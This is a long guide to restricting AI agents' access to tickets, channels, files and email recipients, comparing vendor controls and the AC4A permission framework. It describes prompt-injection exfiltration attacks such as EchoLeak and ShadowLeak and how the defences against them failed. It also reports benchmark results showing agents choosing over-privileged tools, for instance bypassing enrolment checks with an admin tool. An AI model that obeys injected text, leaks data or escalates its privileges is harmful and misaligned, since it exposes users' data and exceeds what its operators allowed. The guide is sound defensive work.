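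A list can also name either the records an agent may reach or the ones it may not. OpenAI once offered a feature, since withdrawn, that copied Google Drive files into ChatGPT. Administrators could include every shared drive except those they listed, or include only those they listed. If the personnel department created a shared drive for salary reviews, ChatGPT would get its files automatically under the first setting, but under the second it would get them only after someone added the drive's ID to the list.

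### Claude Tag's access model

Claude Tag uses most of these methods together. An administrator groups connectors, code repositories, plugins and instructions into a bundle, then chooses where it applies. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* describes three levels: all of Slack, one workspace, or one channel.

A channel gets the access bundles attached to all of Slack, to its workspace, and to the channel itself. A channel's own bundles can only add to the access it inherits. For example, if an administrator gives the whole workspace access to a code repository, a bundle on #checkout cannot remove that access in the channel.

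Claude can use only one credential at a time for a given service. If several bundles hold a credential for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrowest level. Suppose Acme attached a credential for all forty projects' tickets to the whole of Slack, and another for only Checkout's tickets to #checkout. In #checkout, Claude would use the Checkout credential. A request there for another project's tickets would fail, and Claude would not retry with the broader credential.

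That arrangement confines the agent well, but removing it can widen the agent's access. If an administrator detached the bundle from #checkout, expecting to reduce access there, only the inherited credential would remain, and Claude could then open all forty projects from that channel. When two credentials for one service sit at the same level, administrators can't set which one takes precedence, and Anthropic advises against such overlaps.

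Anthropic documents several ways for people who aren't administrators to change who has access. In most workspaces, anyone can join a public channel and then use whatever its bundle grants. Anthropic recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels.

Name patterns pose a further risk because they also determine which channels Claude joins. If an administrator attaches an incident-response bundle to inc-*, Claude joins every public channel that someone creates with a matching name or renames to match. An employee who renamed #lunch to #inc-lunch would bring in both Claude and the incident credentials. Someone could also cut off a real incident channel's access during an outage by renaming it. Administrators can block a pattern to keep Claude out of matching channels, whatever other rules apply.

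Sharing a channel can reduce or extend access. If a company shares a channel between its own workspaces, the bundles on that channel and its workspace stop applying. If it shares the channel with another company and turns Claude on there, bundles attached directly to the channel do apply, including any attached before the channel was shared, so Claude can use their connectors for the other company's staff. According to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, Claude stays off by default in any channel that includes a Slack guest.

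Members of a channel can't change its credentials, but by default those who also belong to the company's Claude organisation can edit its instructions. An instruction such as "discuss only Checkout" may influence Claude's answers, but Anthropic calls such instructions guidance and tells administrators to use access controls when they need to block something.

### OpenAI's content controls

OpenAI's controls can only take access away from what the user's own account can open. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists different options for each service:

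| Service | What an administrator can allow or block | What remains impossible to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Whole shared drives, and My Drive (a user's personal files) | A single folder or file, items shared with a certain group, items with a certain Drive label |
| SharePoint | Site collections (groups of related sites), and items with chosen sensitivity labels | Part of a site collection, unless its items carry an excluded label |
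| Microsoft Teams | Teams, by group ID or sensitivity label | Ordinary one-to-one, group and meeting chats |
| Outlook | Messages with chosen sensitivity labels | A labelled file attached to a message without an excluded label |

A company can't precisely control access to much of its information by blocking channels and shared drives. If it blocked the finance team's channels in Teams, ChatGPT could still read a meeting chat that the user had access to, in which two finance managers discussed the same figures. To hide one folder in Drive, the company has to block the whole shared drive or move the folder elsewhere.

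In Drive, an empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, whereas clearing the lists in Teams removes the restrictions they imposed. An administrator who expected Teams to work like Drive could clear the lists to block all access and end up widening it. OpenAI recommends testing one permitted and one restricted item after each change.

Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission would limit ChatGPT's access to SharePoint more strongly than a list enforced by OpenAI, because Microsoft itself refuses access to unselected sites. But OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists that permission as unsupported for live search, which instead needs permission to read all the sites and files that the user can read. OpenAI then applies the customer's list of allowed site collections. If OpenAI's check failed, Microsoft would still enforce the user's own permissions, but ChatGPT could read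 anything the user can.

For a company worried about leaks, subtraction is the safer design, provided that users' own accounts are reasonably narrow, because a single block is enough to keep an item away from the agent. Under Claude Tag's union, one careless grant at the top applies to every channel below it.

### Slack's restriction on AI

Slack has a setting that closes a channel to AI. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* explains that someone with the right permission opens the channel's settings and selects "Restrict". People can also restrict lists and canvases, which are shared documents. The setting is available on Slack's Enterprise plans.

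People can manage AI access only for channels they belong to. A security administrator who isn't in the legal team's private channel has to join it or ask a member who has permission to manage AI access. The setting applies to one channel at a time, so a new channel is presumably open to AI until someone turns access off.

Slack says the restriction covers search answers, canvas content and responses from Slackbot, its built-in assistant, but does not mention agents from other companies. Acme should therefore treat the setting as a limit on Slack's own AI, and test any other agent separately before relying on the setting to restrict it.

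### Reading and writing need separate sets

Read access determines what an agent can learn, and write access determines what it can damage and who sees the result. An agent rarely needs both kinds of access to the same places. Acme's assistant, for example, reads tickets and posts messages to Slack, but it doesn't need to edit tickets or read Slack messages.

Letting the assistant both read and write in the same place often adds risk without helping the task. If it could comment on Checkout tickets, and customers could see the comments, an instruction hidden in a complaint could make it reply with internal notes, much as the agent in the Supabase demonstration replied with access tokens. If it could read #checkout as well as post there, any member of the channel could add text to the model's input.

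OpenAI lets administrators enable reading and writing actions separately in many of its apps. Administrators can also decide in advance what happens when an app gains new actions, and one option turns on only those that read. That option keeps new actions from changing records but may expose more records, since a new reading action could give access to a kind that nobody considered when setting up the app.

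Separating permission to create items from permission to change or delete them can also help. An assistant that adds meetings to a calendar needs to create events, but with full write access, it could also delete everyone else's.

### AC4A: permissions attached to the resource

Each product described so far has its own controls, so a company that wants one boundary across them has to set it separately in each. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes attaching permissions to the resource itself, such as a ticket or a calendar day, and checking them however the agent tries to reach it. The framework covers agents that call tools and agents that operate a web browser.

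Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy. A calendar might have years that contain months, which contain days. A permission pairs a place in the hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026, and covers everything below that place. Applications define their own actions, usually read, write and create.

When an agent makes a call, AC4A works out whether the user's permissions are enough:

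1. A "permission function" written by the application's developer looks at the call's arguments and lists the permissions the call needs.
2. AC4A subtracts each permission the user has granted for that action. A second function from the developer, resource_difference(Need, Have), returns whatever part of the need remains.
3. If nothing remains for any action, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and can show the user what was missing.

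Suppose a user has allowed an agent to read January 2026 events, and the agent requests events from 1 January to 15 February. If the permission function counts in whole months, the call needs permission for both January and February. AC4A subtracts the January permission, which leaves February uncovered, so it refuses the call. It would also refuse if the user had granted exactly the 46 days requested, because the function rounds the need up to the end of February. It is more dangerous for the function to report too little. If it reported only January, AC4A would approve the call and the agent would also read the first half of February, because AC4A cannot independently detect the error.

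Sharma and Grossman state that the check is sound as long as the subtraction never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a subtraction that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and AC4A would then approve every call. The subtraction must also keep every part of the need that no permission covers.

For browser agents, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of a web page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts the agent has no permission for. Parts that match no entry in the file stay visible, since most of a page is harmless headings and menus. This reverses the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, so a forgotten entry exposes information instead of hiding it. Because the boxes are a visual cover, they also might not stop an agent that reads the page's underlying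 code.

#### The two case studies

The first case study is a game of tic-tac-toe where the protected resource is the record of past games. With no permissions, the agent's request for the list of games failed. With read permission, it could list the games but not delete them, and with write permission it could do both. In the browser version, the list appeared once the user allowed reading, but boxes still covered the delete buttons.

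The second is a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user let the agent read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could find free dates that month, but AC4A refused its requests to read July and to add an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user granted permission to create that booking. AC4A then refused the agent's request to read the user's credit card. The same permissions produced the same limits in the browser, where a box also covered a pop-up advertising rental cars.

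These demonstrations show that the design can work on real websites, but they give little idea of how often it would fail. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and report no rate of missed violations or false denials over a larger set of tasks.

They consider upkeep the main practical limitation. They wrote the Outlook configuration without Microsoft's help, so Microsoft can break it by redesigning a page. The hierarchy is also limited, because a permission on a parent always covers its children. Acme couldn't grant access to the Checkout project but withhold its security tickets unless it modelled the tickets as a separate branch. If a developer adds a new kind of record below an existing one, old permissions cover it immediately. This keeps agents working after an update but also gives them access to data that nobody decided to share.

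Permissions in AC4A last until the user removes them. If a user lets the agent change one meeting on Tuesday, the agent can also delete Tuesday's other meetings, even months later. When the agent lacks a permission, AC4A can have it ask for the permission or look for a way to work without it. AC4A also has a mode called YOLO, in which a language model grants missing permissions automatically. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as "not secure at all".

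### Search, memory, attachments and copies

A rule can stop an agent from opening a record while the record's contents reach the agent by another path.

A company can control which connectors Claude Tag has in each channel, but it can't confine Claude's reading of public messages to that channel. Claude can't read the full history of a channel it hasn't joined, but Anthropic says that it can search all public channels by keyword, as any Slack user can, and that no setting turns this off. Someone in #checkout could therefore ask Claude about a password that an engineer once pasted into a public operations channel.

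Search results can also reveal that a file exists, and a title such as "Closure of the Leeds office" gives away most of the secret even if the agent can't read the file. Tony Redmond (2025), in *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue*, points out that sensitivity labels don't protect a document's metadata, so confidential files can still turn up when someone searches with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. He recommends using Microsoft's separate controls to keep such files out of Copilot. OpenAI also notes that a SharePoint search can identify a file that ChatGPT cannot read.

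Memory carries information from one conversation to another. In Claude Tag, each channel keeps its own notes, but notes that Claude saves from public channels are readable throughout the workspace. For example, Claude could learn from a ticket in a public #checkout channel that refunds are failing and mention it in a sales channel that has no ticket connector. A private channel can read the workspace's notes but saves only to its own, which is sensible because it keeps private information in the channel. OpenAI says information that ChatGPT reads through Google apps may help personalise later use if the user has Memory on. Removing an agent's access to a file doesn't necessarily remove what the agent has already noted about it.

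A rule that checks only an item's own label can miss confidential files attached to it. OpenAI warns that its Outlook control does not separately inspect the labels inside attached files. If someone attaches a spreadsheet labelled confidential to an unlabelled email, an exclusion for confidential messages won't apply.

Copies may be the hardest to track, because an organisation often doesn't know it has made them. Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant, distinguishes connectors that fetch data live from those that copy it into the vendor's own index to speed up search. A copy can stay readable after someone restricts the original, until the vendor updates its index. OpenAI no longer offers administrator-managed syncing, which removes one source of such copies, but ordinary products create them too. According to Google's *Manage third-party data access to Drive*, Slack automatically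 indexes the contents of any Drive file shared there. An administrator might block the finance drive in ChatGPT while the text of a budget from that drive remains in Slack's index, where another agent could find it.

### Asana's cross-customer exposure

All these limits depend on the service keeping each customer's data separate. That separation failed in 2025 at Asana, which makes software for managing projects and tasks. In its quarterly report for the period to 31 July 2025, Asana told investors that a flaw in its MCP feature had "potentially led to certain data in the instances of certain customers being accessible" to the feature's other users.

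The security company UpGuard (2025) published more details from Asana's notice to customers. Asana released the MCP server on 1 May and found the bug on 4 June, so the bug had probably existed for about five weeks. The exposed data could include projects, teams and tasks. Asana said no attack was involved, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's information.

Asana took the server offline when it found the bug, and notified affected customers on 16 June. On its status page, Asana listed "maintenance" from 5 June and first mentioned a bug eleven days later, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). SANS's *NewsBites* reported that Asana had reset every connection by the time the server returned on 17 June, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

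A customer's list of permitted projects could not have prevented this, because the fault was in the server that was supposed to enforce the boundary. But a customer could have limited the damage by connecting through an account with narrow access. UpGuard says the exposure was limited to what the MCP user had permission to see. This most naturally means that an account with access to one project put only that project at risk, while a director's account put much more at risk.

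### Acme's channel and project rules

Acme already has a ticket account that can open only Checkout, so its connector's project rule is a second check in case someone widens that account. The channel rule has no such backing. The team writes these rules:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search tickets | The connector adds Checkout's project ID to every search. The model cannot supply or change it. |
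| Open a ticket | The connector looks up which project the ticket is in now, and returns it only if the answer is Checkout. |
| Linked tickets and attachments | The connector removes the titles of linked tickets from other projects and does not open attachments. |
| Create or change a ticket | Refused. |
| Post a message | Allowed only in the channel with #checkout's ID. Direct messages and file uploads are refused. |
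| Read or search Slack | Refused. |
| Memory and stored copies | The assistant fetches tickets afresh for each task and keeps no notes afterwards. |

New tickets arrive daily, so the team limits the assistant's ticket access by container rather than listing each ticket. The assistant needs only one channel, so the team specifies it by a fixed ID, which is easy to maintain and prevents anyone from redirecting the assistant's posts by giving another channel the name #checkout.

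Because access depends on a ticket's current project, the assistant loses access immediately if an engineer realises that a complaint describes a security hole and moves the ticket to the security team's project. The rule about attachments will cause some false denials, because customers often send screenshots of errors. Acme can accept that at first and allow images later if the summaries suffer.

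The team should also make #checkout private and make one person responsible for its membership. If someone opens the channel to the whole company or a supplier, the channel ID remains valid, so the assistant would keep posting there.

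## Limiting who outside the organisation an agent can send to

Gmail's permission to send mail covers every address, so Acme needs its own rule about recipients. In the simplest version, ordinary code checks the email tool's recipient field and rejects any address outside the approved domains.

However, a small mistake in how the code compares addresses can let the agent send to unapproved recipients, and data can also leave through tools that have no recipient field.

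### OpenAI's Parameter Constraints

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a ready-made control of this kind, called Parameter Constraints. An administrator of a company's ChatGPT workspace uses them to restrict the arguments that a tool accepts. OpenAI gives three main examples:

- An email tool's send_email action accepts only recipients at approved domains.
- Google Drive's share_file action shares files only with people at an approved company domain.
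- GitHub's fetch_issue action accepts only the company's own repositories, using the pattern `^openai\/.*`.

The email and Drive rules limit where data can go, while the GitHub rule limits what the model reads. In the GitHub pattern, the caret makes the match begin at the start of the name, and the slash marks the end of the owner's name. Without the caret, the pattern would also accept a repository called notopenai/tools. Even the correct pattern doesn't keep out all hostile text, because strangers can usually open issues in a company's public repositories. OpenAI also suggests limiting what the model reads by letting it search only messages from approved senders, but hostile text can still get through if someone forges a sender's address.

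According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators set parameter constraints for the whole workspace, and the person who builds an agent can add "action constraints" for that agent. The builder describes the restriction in plain language, ChatGPT generates a rule, and the builder reviews it before saving (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*). The review needs some care, because an instruction like "only people at Acme" leaves unclear whether subsidiaries, contractors or mailing lists count. Anyone with edit access can also configure the agent's apps, so a company-wide ban belongs in the administrator's constraints.

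Action constraints limit what an agent can ask an app to do, but they don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return an email that contains the word.

OpenAI enforces parameter constraints in code and also shows them to the model before it writes a call. Suppose Acme's assistant may email only Acme addresses, and a team member asks it to send a summary to Dana and to a contact at Acme's payment processor. If the model hasn't been shown the rule, it calls the email tool, gets an error and has to infer the cause. It may try another address or look for another tool that reaches the processor. If it has been shown the rule, it can explain the rule to the user, send Dana her copy, and offer to write a version for the outside contact that the user can send.

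OpenAI gives no figures for how much showing the rule helps, but it should reduce failed calls, and people who get an explanation are less likely to demand that someone switch the check off. Showing the rule weakens security very little, since the code refuses the call whether or not an attacker knows the rule. Showing the rule without enforcing it would not protect against prompt injection.

### Writing Acme's email rule

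Acme's scope requires a recipient's address to end in acme.example. A program that applied those words literally would also accept eve@notacme.example, and Eve could register that domain for a few dollars. The table compares four ways to write the rule:

| Recipient field | Contains "acme.example" | Ends in "acme.example" | Ends in "@acme.example" | Each address's domain equals acme.example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
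| dana@acme.example | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| eve@notacme.example | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| eve@acme.example.other.example | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| eve@other.example, dana@acme.example | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| dana@eu.acme.example | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the last rule blocks all three of Eve's attempts. GitHub gives the same advice for web addresses in its documentation for CodeQL, a tool that searches code for security flaws. It recommends splitting the address into its parts before comparing the relevant one.

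Many teams will write the rule as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, which can accept recipients they didn't intend. GitHub's *Missing regular expression anchor* warns that a pattern without markers for the start and end can match in an unexpected place. JSON Schema, the format in which MCP tools describe their arguments, doesn't add those markers automatically, as Liquid Technologies' *Pattern* notes. A developer who enters acme.example as the pattern therefore gets the loosest rule in the table. GitHub also describes a problem with the dot, which matches any character in a regular expression unless the developer escapes it. A pattern meant for mail.acme.example would also accept mailxacme.example.

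Acme's connector can avoid most of this with a short procedure:

1. The tool offers the model a list of recipients, a subject and a plain-text body. It has no fields for copies, blind copies, a reply address or attachments.
2. The connector reads each entry as exactly one email address, and refuses the call if an entry contains anything else.
3. It takes the part after the last @ sign, converts it to lower case and checks that it equals acme.example.
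4. It looks up the address in the staff directory, and refuses groups and unknown addresses.
5. If any recipient fails, it refuses the whole call and returns the address and the reason.

**Subdomains.** If Acme's European staff use eu.acme.example, the team adds it as a second entry. Accepting every subdomain would save work, but mail could then reach outside suppliers, because companies often hand a subdomain to the supplier that runs their newsletter or help desk. Subsidiaries with separate domains need their own entries. Someone must be responsible for each entry, since somebody else can register a domain that lapses. A public mail provider such as gmail.com should never be on the list, because that would admit anyone who uses it.

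When a call lists several recipients, the connector could drop an outside address and send the message to the rest. Dana would then get her summary, but the assistant might report that everyone had received it. Refusing the whole call is clearer, and the model can try again with Dana alone.

**Copies and replies.** OpenAI's email example restricts the "to" field. If a tool also has fields for copies and blind copies, each needs the same rule. Forgetting the blind copy field is worst, because the other recipients can't see who was added. A reply-to address outside the organisation is also a problem, because Dana's answer would go there. Reply and forward tools need separate checks, because a reply tool may take only a message's ID and send the answer to everyone in the thread.

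**Mailing lists.** The address checkout-partners@acme.example passes any domain check, even if half the list's members work for a payment company. Acme's assistant doesn't need to write to groups, so the connector blocks all messages to them. A team whose agent does need to would have to check the group's members before every send, because someone can add an outsider at any time.

Dana may have set her mailbox to forward everything to a personal account, which a check on the arguments in the assistant's tool calls cannot detect. Acme's mail administrator can block automatic forwarding to outside addresses for everyone. An agent that can create forwarding rules is more dangerous, because one rule could keep sending mail out long after the agent has finished. Acme should not give the assistant any tool that edits mailbox settings.

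Business mail services commonly let an administrator restrict which domains an account can send to. If Acme's service does, the team should set that limit on the assistant's mailbox as well, because it would block copies, replies and forwarded messages that the connector missed.

### Data that leaves by other routes

A company can have a perfect rule for email while its agent sends the same data out through a calendar. These are the less obvious routes:

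| Route | Who gets the data | A suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | Everyone invited, who can read the title and description | Apply the email rule to attendees |
| File-sharing link | Anyone who obtains the link | Refuse link sharing and allow only named colleagues |
| Comment on a public page | Anyone who reads the page | Allow comments only on listed pages, and check that they are still private |
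| Channel shared with another company | The other company's staff | Check who is in the channel before posting |
| Web address that carries data | Whoever runs the website | Refuse addresses that the agent composed, or ask a person |
| Image that loads automatically | Whoever runs the server that holds the image | Remove outside images from the agent's output |

The Drive rule in OpenAI's whitepaper checks who an agent shares a file with. A call that opens the file to anyone with the link doesn't specify a recipient, so it needs a separate rule. Checking recipients doesn't work for comments either, because the page's settings determine who can read them.

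According to Anthropic's page on restricting Claude Tag, Claude doesn't operate in channels shared with another company, and no setting changes that. But Anthropic's page on per-channel access describes which connectors apply once a company has turned Claude on in such a channel. An administrator should test whether Claude operates in shared channels before relying on either page.

#### Web addresses and link previews

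Opening a web address sends the address itself to the website, which usually records it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can get a model to load an address with private data attached, then read the data in the site's logs. The user may not notice, because an agent can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

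Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can make the request themselves, because they fetch a page when someone posts a link to show a preview with its title and picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports a test of OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through such apps. With Telegram's default settings, a link in the agent's message leaked data without anyone clicking it, and switching off previews stopped the leak. PromptArmor sells security products, but the mechanism is simple and anyone can repeat the test.

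This affects Acme even though its assistant posts only in #checkout. A malicious ticket could cause the assistant to post a link containing a customer's phone number, and Slack would send the number to the attacker's site when fetching the preview. Willison (2024) reports a fix from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. A program that posts to Slack can turn off previews for a message by setting two options, unfurl_links and unfurl_media, to false. Acme's connector should set both to false on every post, without letting the model change them. It should also remove links to any site except the ticket system, because a colleague might click one. Similarly, emails should be plain text so that Dana's mail program has no outside image to load.

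An agent that browses the web has to contact outside addresses, and a list of trusted sites protects it only partly. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that begins at a trusted site may end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact web address was already public, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. It keeps an index of web pages collected by a crawler that had no access to anyone's conversations. The agent may automatically load any address in the index. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning.

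The agent's choice of address can still reveal a little. An attacker with 1,024 indexed pages could in theory learn log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits from which page the agent loads, roughly enough for three digits of a phone number. Repeated loads would reveal more, but much more slowly than copying a whole record into one address.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a mechanism called Safe Url, which aims to detect requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. When it detects one, OpenAI either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. In Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, the mechanism covers searches as well as page visits, since search queries can also contain private data. Agents that run shell commands need broader restrictions on network access.

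### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that an agent can leak data without any tool for sending it. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Copilot could read an employee's email and files but, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), could not send email on its own.

The attack began with an email from outside the organisation, containing instructions that looked like an ordinary business request. Nobody had to open the email for the attack to work. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data, and the employee's program tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared.

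Microsoft had several defences in place, and each one failed:

- A classifier that looked for prompt injection missed the email because the text seemed to address a person.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers overlooked one way of writing them.
- A content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load images, did block the attacker's site. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, so the attack sent the image request through that service.

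The classifier and the link filter only tried to recognise bad text, so the list of permitted image sites should have stopped the attack. It failed because it checked only the first site a request went to, and one permitted site would forward requests anywhere. An allow-list of recipients at Acme would fail in the same way if an approved address belonged to a mailing list with outside members. Such a list would not have helped against EchoLeak, because Copilot never named a recipient.

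Reddy and Gujral also blame the attack on mixing outsiders' email with internal documents. They recommend separating the two and tracking where each piece of text came from. This would address an earlier step in the attack, but it requires rules about which data may flow where, as well as limits on individual tools.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the route worked in a real product, but not that anyone lost data through it.

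Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete leak from an AI product in production, but the route it used was older. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher recalls telling OpenAI in early 2023 about a leak that needed no click from the user. Bing Chat had the same problem, and Microsoft responded that May with a content security policy that generally blocked images. EchoLeak got past the same type of control two years later. In *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft disclosed another flaw through which an outsider could extract information from Copilot.

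A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked against Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find personal details in the inbox and visit a web address containing them. The researchers said the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests, and OpenAI has fixed the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*. The request came from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the customer's network, so the customer's firewall could not have detected it and only OpenAI could have blocked it.

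### Settings that restrict accounts instead of recipients

Administrators can easily choose the wrong setting, because several products use a list of domains for different purposes. Suppose Acme enters acme.example in each of these:

| Setting | What it allows | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter Constraints on an email tool | Messages to addresses at acme.example | An email to a stranger |
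| Manage domains, in ChatGPT | Members to connect app accounts at acme.example | A member connecting a personal Gmail account |
| Verified-domain restriction, in ChatGPT | Accounts at acme.example to connect only to Acme's own workspaces | Alice connecting her work account to her personal ChatGPT |
| Domains tab, in Claude Tag | Network requests to the host acme.example | Requests to hosts that nobody has listed |

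Only Parameter Constraints limit who receives an email. If Acme set up only Manage domains, the assistant would have to connect through an Acme account but could email anyone from it.

According to OpenAI's current help page, the Manage domains setting controls which accounts members can connect, and an empty list allows accounts from every domain. OpenAI's whitepaper directs administrators to the same setting to configure domain restriction, but describes it as a way to "restrict external calls to approved domains", which sounds like a limit on destinations.

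Account limits still help to prevent leaks. If a member connects a personal Google Drive, the agent could copy a company file into it without sharing the file with anyone, so no recipient rule would apply. OpenAI's verified-domain restriction blocks new connections but doesn't disconnect existing ones, so an administrator who turns it on also has to find and remove the old connections.

### When the agent has to write to outsiders

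A customer support agent couldn't do its job under an internal-only rule. A longer allow-list doesn't help much, because customers write from public mail providers and new customers arrive every day. The list can include individual addresses for a few known partners, but customers need a different kind of rule.

It is usually best not to let the model choose the recipient. In customer support, for example, the reply tool can accept only a ticket number and a message, and the server looks up the customer's address. An instruction to write to another address then has no effect, because the tool has no address field. The agent must not be able to edit the contact on a ticket, and the server should take the address from the customer's account, not from the text of the complaint.

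This rule does not stop an attacker who is also a customer. The attacker can open a ticket, which makes them its contact, and include an instruction to reply with other customers' records. If the agent complies, the reply goes to a permitted recipient but contains data they should not see. The agent's access should therefore also be limited to that customer's records while it works on the ticket.

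Alternatively, the agent can write a draft and a person can send it. The person can check the recipient and the content, which suits unusual messages, attachments and the first email to a new contact. The agent's account should then be unable to send. This is hard to arrange in Gmail, because the gmail.modify permission covers both drafts and sending. A team can avoid the problem by having the agent save its drafts in the ticket system.

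OpenAI's workspace agents do something close to this. By default they ask for approval before write actions, although a builder can switch that off. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* lists sending an email and adding a calendar event among the steps that can require approval. Either way, someone has to read the messages properly, and a person who approves two hundred a day probably won't.

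A quota limits how much can go wrong when nobody checks each message. If a support agent normally writes to 40 customers a day, a cap of 60 leaves room for a busy day and stops an attacker from using the agent to email thousands of people. The server should count recipients instead of messages, since one message can have many. It should also limit length and attachments, because a single email could contain the whole customer list.

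A quota can't prevent the first leak, so it works best when added to the ticket-contact rule. A support team could let the agent answer routine tickets under both limits, and require a person to send anything with an attachment or a new recipient.

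## Enforcing the limits on each tool call

Acme has decided which tickets, channels and recipients its assistant may reach. The team could write those limits into the assistant's instructions, which the model reads before each conversation, or have a program check every tool call before it runs.

The instruction "email only people at Acme" makes the model less likely to write to a stranger, and that is usually enough. But the model's output also depends on everything else it has read, including a malicious ticket. A program that compares the recipient's domain with acme.example returns the same result regardless of what the ticket contains.

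In Claude Tag, Anthropic distinguishes connections and plugins, which determine what Claude can do, from instructions and memory, which shape how it does it. Custom instructions are "guidance, not an enforced guardrail". AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* says that limits written only into a prompt are insufficient, and recommends an external check before the tool runs, regardless of how the agent arrived at the call. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a rule, whereas engineers can sometimes prove that an ordinary program does.

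A limit typed in plain language can still become an enforced rule. ChatGPT, for example, generates action constraints from what the builders of workspace agents type. OpenAI says that administrators' Parameter Constraints have "deterministic enforcement". It doesn't use that phrase for action constraints, but it describes the two in nearly the same words, so they very probably work the same way. The sentence "email only people at Acme" would then be a rule in ChatGPT's constraint box but only guidance in Claude Tag's instructions.

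### Agents that choose more power than they need

There are reasons to check tool calls in code even when no attacker is involved. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool than a task requires when nobody is trying to mislead them.

The benchmark has 544 scenarios, each with a request and six tools. Three of the tools have modest privileges, and the other three have more, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs the more privileged tools.

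Each modest tool fails on its first call with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and works on the second. The agent has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted its behaviour as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying every modest one.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, called the ordinary enrolment tool and got an error with an instruction to retry. It then used an administrator's tool to force the enrolment past the usual checks, although two other ordinary tools were available.

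Six of the eleven models in the main test did something like this in more than 30% of scenarios. These overall rates come from the paper's text or follow from its breakdown by type of risk:

| Model | Over-privileged scenarios |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
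| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |

Failed calls made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The test penalizes agents that switch tools, because every new tool fails once, while an agent that repeats its first call succeeds. The scores therefore partly measure whether an agent retries a failed call, which still matters to Acme because real services often fail.

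Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, AgentAlign, on two small models. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing to do harm and choosing the less privileged of two permitted tools seem to be different skills.

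Instructing the agent to prefer modest tools, and to retry before using a powerful one, reduced how often it used powerful tools. The instructions helped less once calls started failing, which is when the agent most needed them.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed three small Qwen models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for finishing with modest tools and penalise them for using a powerful one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 18.9%, the lowest of the three. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on general tests. But the training used the same pattern of failures as the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

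A model that makes the wrong choice in 18.9% of scenarios still needs an external check on its tool calls. Newer models probably do better, so the check would have fewer calls to refuse. An operator can also avoid the problem by not giving the agent the powerful tools.

### Where the check can run

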